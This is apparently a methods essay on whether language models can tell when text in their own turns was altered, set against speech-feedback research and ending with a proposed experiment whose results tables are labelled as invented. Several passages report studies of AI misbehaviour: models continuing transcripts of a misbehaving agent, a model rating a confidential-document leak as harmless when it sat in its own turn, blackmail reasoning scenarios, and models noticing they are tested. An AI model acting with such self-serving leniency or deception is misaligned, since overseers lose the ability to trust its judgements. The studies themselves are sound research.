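In language models, the equivalent trace can be invisible to the researcher. Wang and colleagues saved transcripts in the testing program Inspect, then reloaded them and asked models who had written them. OpenAI's server had attached an identifier to GPT-5.2's messages. When Inspect reloaded the messages, it sometimes added this identifier to the end of each one as a tag full of encoded characters. The tag didn't appear in Inspect's transcript viewer, but the tested model could read it. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said it had not written one such transcript and gave the tag as a reason.

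On chat transcripts, leaving the tags in changed how often Opus 4.5 gave a particular answer about authorship by 24 percentage points. On software repair transcripts, the change was 8.5 points in the other direction, but this is a difference of only about 4 of 47 transcripts and could be chance. Researchers can avoid this problem by stripping out such data and checking the raw text that reaches the model.

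A model's explanation doesn't reliably show which trace it used. Opus 4.5 nearly always cited the visible tag around altered reasoning. But the unaltered replies that Wang and colleagues print from this condition have the same tag, and the model rarely flagged unaltered replies. If those examples are typical, the model can't have detected the alterations from the tag alone.

Differences in style between an insertion and the model's own writing are harder to remove. In the main preference experiment, the tested model wrote its own insertions on request. When other models reworded these insertions, the odds of detection rose about fivefold for Claude Opus 4.5, sixfold for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not change for Gemini 3 Flash.

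Wang and colleagues then gave each model five of its ordinary replies to imitate when writing the insertions. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34 to 6 per cent for reasoning, from 35 per cent to zero for openings and from 9 per cent to zero for earlier turns. Sonnet 4.5's rate for reasoning fell from 89 to 4 per cent. So most of the detection in that experiment seems to have depended on how the text was written.

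This control may also remove some of the real evidence. An insertion that closely imitates a model's ordinary replies is closer to what the model would have predicted, so even an ideal monitor would find it harder to detect. Imitation by a different model can also leave its own traces. Wang and colleagues showed conversations to 14 models, and several of the models rated paraphrases and style imitations as slightly more suspicious than ordinary replacements.

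### Oddness mistaken for authorship

A strange word stands out whoever wrote it, so Cetoli's "canoe" is weak evidence about self-monitoring. In speech, oddness can instead weaken the response. Sreedhar and Daliri shifted the vowel of "head" either towards "had" or in a perpendicular direction, away from the vowels of English. Speakers responded less to the second shift, which sounded unnatural.

They also moved their voices in roughly the same direction after both shifts, towards the vowel of "hid". That opposes a shift towards "had", but it doesn't undo the other shift. So a change in the voice after an alteration isn't always a correction. Experimenters can check by varying the direction of the alteration, because a true correction should change direction too.

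A model can detect insertions at a high rate just because they are extremely odd. Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite insertions in pirate dialect, in capital letters with many exclamation marks, or in cute internet baby talk. Sonnet 4.5 flagged nearly all of them. Gemma 3 27B, which had flagged almost no ordinary insertions, flagged 96 per cent of the baby talk, 33 per cent of the pirate dialect and 1 per cent of the capitals. A researcher who tried only baby talk might have concluded that Gemma was very good at recognising its own output.

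An unexpected opinion can also make text seem foreign. For Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of detection were 3.7 times higher when the insertion opposed the model's preference than when it matched. For Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the odds were about 1.7 to 1.8 times higher, a much smaller effect than that of rewording. Two models with similar detection rates may therefore rely on different clues.

One control is to include trials that are odd for another reason and have the model classify each trial by type. In one version of their experiment, Singh and colleagues had the model choose between altered activations, a manipulated prompt and no change. In a text experiment, the comparison trials could contain unlikely words sampled from the model itself.

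### Suggestion and readiness to say yes

Some speakers say "yes" more readily than others, but in a model the alteration itself can make "yes" more likely, whatever the question.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025). They injected a concept into the model while it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They measured the logits of "YES" and "NO", the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens.

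With a strong injection in the first layer, the model appeared to detect the change with 97.3 per cent accuracy. Hahami and colleagues then made the same injection but asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection raised "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.22 for these questions and by 3.19 for the question about the injection. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

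The 97.3 per cent accuracy is adjusted for the model's initial preference for "NO", so it doesn't mean that the model usually answered "YES". Without an injection, "NO" led by 3.96. The injection shifted the answer towards "YES" by 3.19, which still left "NO" ahead by about 0.77, or odds of roughly 2 to 1. In later layers, the injection moved answers to both kinds of question slightly towards "NO", which could hide an ability to detect it.

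Hahami and colleagues avoided the problem by asking questions that a general bias towards "yes" wouldn't help the model answer. When they altered one of ten sentences, the model picked the right one up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. When they altered two sentences by different amounts, it identified the stronger alteration up to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Both abilities were limited to early layers. However, the model could still be picking the sentence that seems strangest.

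Warnings raise a related problem. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 that someone might have inserted text into its turns, its detection of insertions that opposed its preferences rose by 24 to 28 percentage points, and its resistance to them rose by 17 to 45. The warning also made the model doubt itself, and in the version with an earlier turn, it moved away from unaltered answers in 12 per cent of trials, up from 1 per cent. False alarms mostly stayed low, so the warning probably improved detection as well as making the model more suspicious.

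The wording of the question can also give the model clues. One of their prompts listed signs of tampering, such as phrasing that didn't match the model's own. A model that then cites its phrasing may only be repeating the prompt. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a model that reported an injected thought about poetry added that knowing this could happen might have made it more sensitive. That reply isn't evidence about the cause, and only a control can test whether the warning had this effect. The basic control is to give the same warning and ask the same question on unaltered trials. Asking an unrelated yes-or-no question after each altered reply would show whether the alteration had shifted the model's answers in general.

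### Judging authorship by quality

Logan and Crump's typists took credit for words that the computer had corrected. Models can make a similar mistake. In Wang's tests on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a repair as their own when it had succeeded than when it had failed. Gemini once read a repair by Sonnet 4.5 that ended with a passing test and claimed to remember "the whole thinking process".

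This bias can produce above-chance scores without any self-recognition. Suppose a model succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks and the other models succeed on 30 per cent. If it labels every successful transcript as its own and every failed one as another model's, it will be right about 60 per cent of its own transcripts and 70 per cent of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 65 per cent. Scoring successes and failures separately removes this advantage.

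Apparent authorship can also affect how a model judges quality. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write software patches and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. A model gave its rating in the same reply, in its next turn or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message. In the new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 in the same reply and 0.92 in the next turn, mainly because the model rated its failing patches too highly.

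The same model rated the same patches in both formats, so the drop can't be due to the model not knowing which patches worked. The format alone doesn't explain it either, because the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches placed in its own turns. Telling a model that it had written a patch usually moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognise their own answers in some way. Familiar wording might be enough to explain the drop, though, since a model's own patches are also the kind it finds most predictable.

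Khullar and colleagues also found leniency toward a set of harmful computer actions that the rating model hadn't generated. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when asked just after the leak appeared in its own turn.

In an altered-feedback experiment, a model might disown an inserted mistake because the work is bad, or excuse it because it appears in the model's own turn. The first bias would raise the detection rate and the second would lower it. Inserting text of the same quality as the original guards against both. Researchers can measure the leniency by having the model judge the same text in a new conversation.

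### Alterations that change the task

An experiment can also change the process it is meant to measure. Sreedhar and Daliri found that speakers corrected less as they heard more alterations. A single altered word also changed how speakers began the next word, although the feedback for that next word was normal. The researchers excluded these words from their estimate of normal speech, and had speakers read unaltered sentences between groups of words to let the effect fade.

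Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found that editing a model's reasoning can change how the model uses it. They gave gpt-oss-20B additions such as 111 + 435, which it worked through in steps. After 111 + 400 = 511, the next step was 511 + 30. They changed this to 611 + 30 and checked whether the model wrote 641 or 541. On average across the steps they tested, the model followed the changed number only 39.3 per cent of the time.

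The model may rely on its written steps more than this result suggests, because the edit itself could have caused it to stop using a step it normally would. To test this, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier position, during 20 unedited problems. They then forced it to use those patterns on edited problems. For the step above, it followed the changed number 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when its attention was free to shift. When forced to use patterns from other edited problems, it followed the changed number 14.7 per cent of the time, so fixing the attention did not by itself cause the increase.

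The model therefore seems to use this step in ordinary reasoning but to rely on other information when a digit is wrong. That shift in attention is a form of registration, though it needn't involve self-monitoring, since anyone who can add could spot the wrong digit. An edit can also have little effect either because the model never used the step or because it detected the error and worked around it. The shift was weaker for most other steps and may not carry over to harder problems.

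Fixing the attention pattern is a useful control, but it requires access to the network and is itself an intervention. Exposure to earlier alterations is easier to control, because researchers can start every trial from a fresh copy of the conversation, so that each alteration is the first in the model's context.

### Confounds peculiar to models

Training can teach a model to react to alterations without teaching it to monitor itself. Kang and colleagues point out that human writing contains small errors, so a model that predicts it well must learn to handle them. A developer might also train a model on prefilled conversations to make it refuse harmful openings. The model could then disown any harmful text in its turn, including text it had written.

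Wang and colleagues faced this uncertainty when they gave models transcripts of an AI agent misbehaving and let them continue. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misbehaviour about 94 per cent of the time and Claude 3 Haiku about 58 per cent. Success correlated more closely with a model's release date than with its size. Newer models might behave better, recognise misbehaviour more easily, detect the prefill or realise that they are being tested. Comparing versions of a model from before and after a known stage of training would help, but most developers don't publish those versions. Researchers can also use kinds of alteration that are unlikely to have appeared in training.

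Deleting a model's reasoning may also make its real answer look as unexpected as an inserted one, which would make insertions harder to detect and false alarms more common. Khullar and colleagues note that the deletion makes a model's own text slightly off-policy, although their models remained lenient towards it. Researchers should delete the reasoning in both conditions or keep it in both. They should also calculate surprisal from the context the model has when they question it, which may differ from the original context.

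Finally, language models usually score the results. Wang's judges agreed closely on which option a reply finally chose, with a kappa of 0.917, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They agreed less on whether a reply had continued normally, sought verification, made a correction or refused, with pairs of judges giving the same label to 77 to 87 per cent of replies. Even those figures may overstate the judges' reliability, because most replies fell into one category. If two judges each chose 85 per cent of replies at random and labelled them "continue", they would still agree on more than 72 per cent.

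Kang and colleagues compared people with a model judge. They labelled 60 of the replies to edited sums by hand, and the judge labelled all 3,072:

| What the model did after the edit | Human labels | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Openly corrected the error | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that made the error harmless | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Gave the right answer without acknowledging the error | 13.3% | 6.0% |

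The human-labeled sample is small, but only two of its replies followed the error, compared with the seven expected from the judge's rate. The categories are also hard to apply. Kang and colleagues' example for the last row includes the words "Wait, let's recalc", which other researchers might count as open correction. Human labels on a larger sample would show how far the judge can be trusted, especially if neither the people nor the judge knew which replies had been altered.

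### What is easier with a model

One confound from speech experiments does not apply to language models. Speakers hear part of their own voice through the skull, and a model has no such second route. *Bone conduction facilitates self-other voice discrimination* found that this sound helps people tell their own voice from someone else's. According to *Perceived difficulty of upwind shouting is a misconception*, airborne sound dominates in most vowels, but sound through bone can dominate between 1,000 and 2,000 hertz. The second formant of many vowels lies in that range, so Ronayette's speakers, whose second formant the computer shifted, may have heard some of the true one despite the masking noise.

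Playback is also simpler with a model, because its text can be replayed without adjustment. Speech researchers often compare speaking with listening to a recording, but speakers hear their own voice partly through bone, and a recording doesn't reach them that way. *Audio-Vocal Monitoring System Revealed by Mu-Rhythm Activity* adjusted the balance of high and low frequencies to make recordings sound more like the voice people hear when they speak. Other attempts to imitate this sound have had inconsistent results.

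Researchers can also save every token and setting, then repeat a trial under new conditions. Kang and colleagues ran the same 256 additions under each attention condition, whereas a human speaker would have begun to learn from the first run. But replaying a saved transcript reproduces the trial exactly only if the model receives the same raw text as before. In Wang's experiment, for example, hidden tags entered the text when the software reloaded its records.

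## Design of an experiment that separates self-monitoring from anomaly detection

A model that notices a swapped word might be checking it against what it was going to write, or it might find the word odd, as any reader would. To separate these explanations, an experiment needs conditions in which they predict different results. Two experiments by G. and Lindsey contain most of the necessary parts. In one, five models read one another's answers. In the other, the researchers extended the same text with words from 20 different ranks of the model's prediction. They did not combine the two experiments, or ask the models in either one whether anyone had altered the text. The following proposal combines them and adds that question.

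### The passages

Two open-weight models, A and B, of similar ability but from different developers, each answer the same 400 open-ended questions. The researchers need each model's full probabilities to choose the swaps, which rules out most commercial models. Both models sample at a temperature of 1 and discard no tokens, so a word's predicted probability is also the probability that the program will pick it.

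Some way into each reply, the researchers stop at a point where several words could plausibly come next. They make five versions of the passage, all ending at that word. Suppose the author has written "A lighthouse is a tall" and the next word it samples is "tower":

| Version | Last word | Surprisal for the author |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | "tower" | As sampled |
| Sham | A fresh sample, perhaps "structure" or "tower" again | As sampled |
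| Low-surprisal swap | "building" | About 2 nats (14% probability) |
| Medium-surprisal swap | "column" | About 5 nats (0.7%) |
| High-surprisal swap | "chimney" | About 8 nats (0.03%) |

Every swap fits the grammar of the sentence. The researchers choose its position using only the model's predictions, before they see which word the model sampled. If they skipped positions where the sampled word looked strange, the unaltered passages would be too ordinary and the swaps would stand out. The program changes only one word per passage and doesn't alter anything the model writes afterwards, so the model can comment freely on the odd word.

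### Sham resampling

The original word and the sham word come from the same distribution, so no reader could tell from the text which is which. But the sham word goes through all the software that makes the swaps. If a model reports more alterations in sham passages than in unaltered ones, the software is probably leaving a trace, such as the hidden tags in Wang's transcripts.

The researchers should keep a sham word even when it repeats the original, because redrawing until it differs would change how often each word appears. Suppose only two words are possible, "tower" with a probability of 80 per cent and "structure" with 20. If the sham had to differ from the original, it would be "structure" 80 per cent of the time, four times as often as the model would write it. The researchers should leave out repeats only when they measure how a changed word affects later text.

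The sham also measures how much an ordinary change of wording affects the later text. *Thought Branches* compared sentences that a model resampled at a given point in its reasoning with sentences taken from elsewhere. In the blackmail scenarios, the resampled sentences had no effect on the nearby reasoning 11 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 28 per cent for sentences from elsewhere. The resampled sentences weren't true shams, because the researchers kept only those that expressed a chosen meaning, such as doubt. Still, a natural replacement can redirect a reply, so a change in later text doesn't by itself mean that the model detected anything.

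### Two authors and two readers

Both models read all 4,000 passages. Each passage appears in the reader's own turn, whoever wrote it, because models often treat errors in their own turn differently from errors in the user's. The instructions are also the same for every passage. In the comparison by Napa and colleagues, the prompt for a model's own text referred to "your chain of thought", while the other prompt stated that another model had written the reasoning, so any effect of authorship was mixed with any effect of wording.

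Model B's answers show what a competent outsider can detect in A's text. If B were simply the weaker model, though, A would look as if it had special access. Using both models in both roles cancels differences in overall ability:

own-text advantage = ½ × [(A reading A − A reading B) + (B reading B − B reading A)]

Earlier comparisons, none of which used altered text, give mixed evidence on whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and neither predicted itself better than the other model did. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, models generally estimated their own output distributions better than other models did.

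A model could also detect swaps better in its own text because the wording is familiar, so the researchers should compare passages in which the words before the swap had about the same average surprisal for the model reading them.

Words to which the two models assign very different probabilities provide a further check. Suppose A gives "column" a probability of 0.2 per cent and B gives it 15 per cent. If A flags any word to which it assigns a low probability, it should flag "column" equally often in A's passages and B's, but if A checks its own output against its predictions, it should flag "column" mainly in passages it wrote.

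### Four copies of each trial

Asking a model whether its text was altered can change what it does next. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open-weight models solve mathematics problems and state their confidence after each step. At the first wrong step, Theron replaced the stated confidence with either 10 or 95 per cent. Inserting 10 per cent raised the rate of later correction by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. When the step was correct, inserting doubt reduced the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. Expressing doubt can evidently cause corrections whether or not the model has found an error.

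The researchers therefore run each trial four times from the same saved point. They use the first run to measure registration. The reader continues the text, and the researchers compare the entropy of its next eight predictions with the entropy in a separate branch that continues from the original word. Cetoli describes this comparison as more thorough, but chose a faster one.

The second copy measures correction. The reader finishes the reply, and a judge who doesn't know which version the reply started from marks whether the later text withdraws the last word, returns to the original meaning or builds on the new one. Sampling several continuations per passage makes this measure more precise. In one example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), four answers per question halve the variance of the result, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises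 against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because that changes the behaviour under study.

To collect volunteered reports, the third copy adds an instruction that the model may append a note about anything unusual, without mentioning alterations. The fourth copy ends at the last word, followed immediately by a question about whether the program replaced that word. The reader has written nothing after the swap, so it can't infer the answer from a contradiction in its own continuation, as Claude Opus 4.5 may have done in Wang's experiment.

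### Fitting a detection curve

These invented results show how the researchers would analyse the fourth copy. Model A reads 400 passages of each kind by each author:

| Version | "Yes" on A's passages | d′ | "Yes" on B's passages | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 48 (12%) | – | 72 (18%) | – |
| Low-surprisal swap | 60 (15%) | 0.14 | 76 (19%) | 0.04 |
| Medium-surprisal swap | 140 (35%) | 0.79 | 128 (32%) | 0.45 |
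| High-surprisal swap | 300 (75%) | 1.84 | 284 (71%) | 1.46 |

Each d′ compares a row with the unaltered passages by the same author. A rate of exactly 0 or 100 per cent would make d′ infinite, so researchers often adjust every rate slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) gives the usual formula:

adjusted rate = (number of "yes" answers + 0.5) / (number of trials + 1)

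For medium swaps in A's own passages, the adjusted hit and false-alarm rates are 140.5/401 and 48.5/401, which give a d′ of −0.38 − (−1.17), or 0.79. This is 0.34 higher than the d′ for B's passages, with a margin of error of about ±0.28 if the trials are independent. The raw "yes" rates, 35 per cent for A's passages and 32 per cent for B's, make the difference look much smaller because A also gave more false alarms on B's text.

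The adjustment doesn't help if the test is too easy. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), every model had a hit rate close to 100 per cent, so differences in d′ reflected only false alarms. Swaps like "canoe" would probably also push hit rates close to 100 per cent, so even the high-surprisal swaps should make some sense.

A detection curve uses the surprisal of each individual word, S, instead of three broad groups:

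P("yes") = f + (1 − f) / (1 + e^(−a(S − τ)))

Here f is the false-alarm rate, a is the steepness of the curve and τ is the detection threshold, the surprisal at which the curve is halfway between f and 1. The invented answers for A's own passages fit a threshold of about 6.6 nats, which is the surprisal of a word with a probability of roughly 1 in 700. For B's passages, the threshold is about 7.2 nats.

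Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, fitted a similar curve, without the false-alarm term, to the answers of 44 open models asked whether using a tool would help in a given situation. Their results give two reasons to show the raw rates beside the curve. The models' answers changed abruptly when the tool went from harmful to neutral, and hardly varied before or after that point. In 9 of the 21 models with the best-measured thresholds, the "yes" rate never reached one half, so the threshold had to be extrapolated.

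They also reversed the question, asking, for example, whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four models, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "No". To check for this preference, the swap experiment should reverse its question on half the trials and ask an unrelated yes-or-no question on a few extra copies.

When we use d′, we assume that a change in a model's readiness to say "yes" does not affect its sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) found this approximately true of language models' judgements about texts. But the effect of telling a model how common one kind of text was depended strongly on the wording. The shift in a trained version of Gemma 3 4B was 10.65 nats with one wording and 5.61 with another. Any statement about how often the program replaces words should therefore be identical in every condition.

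### How many trials the experiment needs

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 55 per cent, and half the passages are altered, so guessing would give 50. The researchers want an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. The number of trials they need is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780

With 200 trials, the true accuracy has to be about 60 per cent for the same chance of a significant result. An observed score of 57 per cent would be significant, but a model whose true accuracy is 57 per cent would reach that score only about half the time.

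The 400 questions provide 400 unaltered passages and 400 with each kind of swap for every pairing of author and reader. Each comparison then has 800 trials, enough to detect an accuracy of 55 per cent. This also gives the researchers an 80 per cent chance of finding an own-text advantage of 5 points averaged over both readers, or of about 7 points for one reader alone. They should start with more than 400 questions, because matching for familiarity will discard some passages. Four copies of 4,000 passages, each read by two readers, make 32,000 runs before any repeats, about a sixth of the trials in Cetoli's benchmark.

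These calculations treat the trials as independent, but versions of the same passage are related. Miller found that accounting for this kind of dependence tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. In Theron's data, one model's stated confidence rose slightly less at errors than at matched correct steps. The difference was significant when Theron counted each solution separately (p = 0.012) but not after averaging by problem (p = 0.059). The researchers should estimate uncertainty in the swap experiment by resampling whole questions, each with all its versions.

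An experiment with too few trials can miss real effects. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns that when such an experiment does find a significant effect, it is also more likely to exaggerate the effect or get its direction wrong.

### Trial counts behind the published null results

Napa and colleagues ran each model once on 198 science questions, 200 mixed questions and 30 mathematics problems. The two larger sets could reliably detect above-chance accuracy only if it was about 60 per cent or more, and the mathematics set only if it was about 75 per cent or more. Their comparison of a model's own reasoning with another model's was less sensitive than the tests on the larger sets, because with 200 trials on each side, a true difference must be about 14 points to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected.

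The experiments could therefore have missed a modest advantage for a model's own text, but the results show no sign of one. On another question set, DeepSeek V3.2 was much better at detecting the irrelevant sentence in another model's reasoning than in its own.

Wang and colleagues had larger samples. They accepted only models with at least 327 stable preferences, enough for a 95 per cent chance of distinguishing 60 per cent from 50. Later filtering left DeepSeek V3 with 295 passages in one condition. Gemma 3 27B flagged almost nothing in conditions with 553 to 667 passages each. An extreme reluctance to say "not me" could explain that result, but the samples are too large for it to be chance.

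Theron's results vary by model, but stated confidence barely separated wrong steps from sound ones in any of the four (AUROC 0.500 to 0.561). Three of the models each had 489 to 761 solutions with errors, while Phi-4 had only 66, from 25 problems. Phi-4's confidence did not fall by 10 points or more at any of the 57 errors where Theron could measure a drop. If such drops occurred at 5 per cent of errors, the chance of seeing none in 57 would be about 1 in 20.

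### What each explanation predicts

The sham should be indistinguishable from the unaltered passage under every explanation. The other results should differ:

| Result | Self-monitoring | Anomaly detection | Style recognition | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to unaltered passages | Rare for both authors | Rare for both authors | More common for the other author | Equally common for both authors |
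| d′ as surprisal rises | Rises | Rises | Stays near zero | Stays near zero, or "yes" also rises on unrelated questions |
| d′ on own passages, after matching | Higher | No higher | No higher | No higher |
| Outside reader on the same passages | Does worse | Does as well | Also near zero | Also near zero |
| Words that surprise only this reader | Flags them mainly in its own passages | Flags them equally in both | Does not single them out | Does not single them out |
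| Reversed question | Answer reverses | Answer reverses | Answer reverses | Answer stays the same |

A real model will probably show a mixture. In the invented data, A has a higher d′ on its own passages, as self-monitoring predicts, but it also answers "yes" more often to B's unaltered passages, which suggests some recognition of style. The same comparison works for the entropy measure. If a swap raised entropy more in a model's own passages but d′ did not depend on the author, the model would be registering a difference that didn't affect its reports.

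Even if every result matched the first column, the mechanism would remain uncertain. Singh and colleagues point out that a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state passed a threshold. Such a rule might detect alterations reliably without representing anything about its own states. Likewise, a model might use a stricter surprisal cut-off whenever a text looks like its own. Ruling this out would require intervening inside the network, such as by replacing cached states while leaving the passage unchanged.

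### A variant with sustained swaps

To test whether the model adapts within a context, the researchers ask it for a list of 60 buildings, with one word for the size of each. They replace every "large" with "big" in entries 16 to 45 and leave the first and last 15 entries unchanged. They alter only the size word, so the model can still comment on the swaps elsewhere in the list.

At each entry, the researchers record the probabilities of "large" and "big" before the program makes any swap. This separates the model's tendency to write each word from the effect of the latest swap. Suppose "large" starts at 80 per cent and "big" at 10. If "large" climbs to 90 during the swaps, the model is counteracting them, but if it falls to 60 while "big" rises to 30, the model is shifting towards the substituted word.

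The model is more likely to follow the alterations than to oppose them, because language models readily continue patterns in their context. Following them would be little evidence of self-monitoring, since a list by another author with "big" in the same places should have the same effect. The researchers therefore need that list as a control, along with a sham list in which the program redraws each size word from the model's own prediction. If the model opposed the alterations more strongly in its own list than in the other author's, that would be the closest counterpart to a speaker's adaptation. This opposition should fade over the last 15 entries, and disappear if the researchers delete the altered entries and everything the model wrote after them.

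The researchers can stop separate copies after 1, 5, 15 or 30 swaps and ask about the latest size word. Lind's speakers became alert after they caught one exchange, and a model's detection threshold might also fall. Asking the same question at the same points in the sham list would show whether the model had become better at detecting swaps or just more likely to say "yes".
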